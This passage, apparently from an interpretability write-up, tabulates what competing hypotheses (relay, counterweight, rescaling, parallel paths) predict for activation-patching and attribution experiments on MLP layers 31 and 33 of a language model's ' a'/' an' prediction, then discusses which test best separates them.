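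| Attribution, apple minus lemon | MLP 33 differs towards " an" | MLP 33 differs towards " an" | MLP 33 differs towards " a" | MLP 31 holds nearly all of the difference | Layers before MLP 31 differ towards " an" |
| Attribution, patched minus lemon | MLP 33 does not move | MLP 33 moves towards " an" | MLP 33 moves towards " a" | Writes hardly move, but the scale grows | Later layers need not move |
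| MLP 31 patched to the logits only | 49% | Below 49% | Above 49% | About 49%, if MLP 31's output causes the rescaling | 49% |
| MLPs 31 and 33 patched together | Above 49% | No increase if the relay is complete | No increase if it responds equally in both contexts | No increase | No increase |
| Interaction $I$ | Zero | Negative | Positive | Near zero | Zero |
| MLP 33 held at its lemon output | No change | Recovery falls | Recovery rises | No change | No change |
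| Final scale held fixed | Little change | Little change | Little change | Recovery rises to nearly 100% | Little change |

Miller's guess belongs in the parallel column. The joint patch is its clearest test because the other explanations, in their simplest forms, do not predict an increase.

A counterweight is easier to miss because it accounts for none of the missing logits if it opposes MLP 31 equally in the apple and patched runs. Attribution in the patched run would reveal it, as would holding the layer's output fixed.
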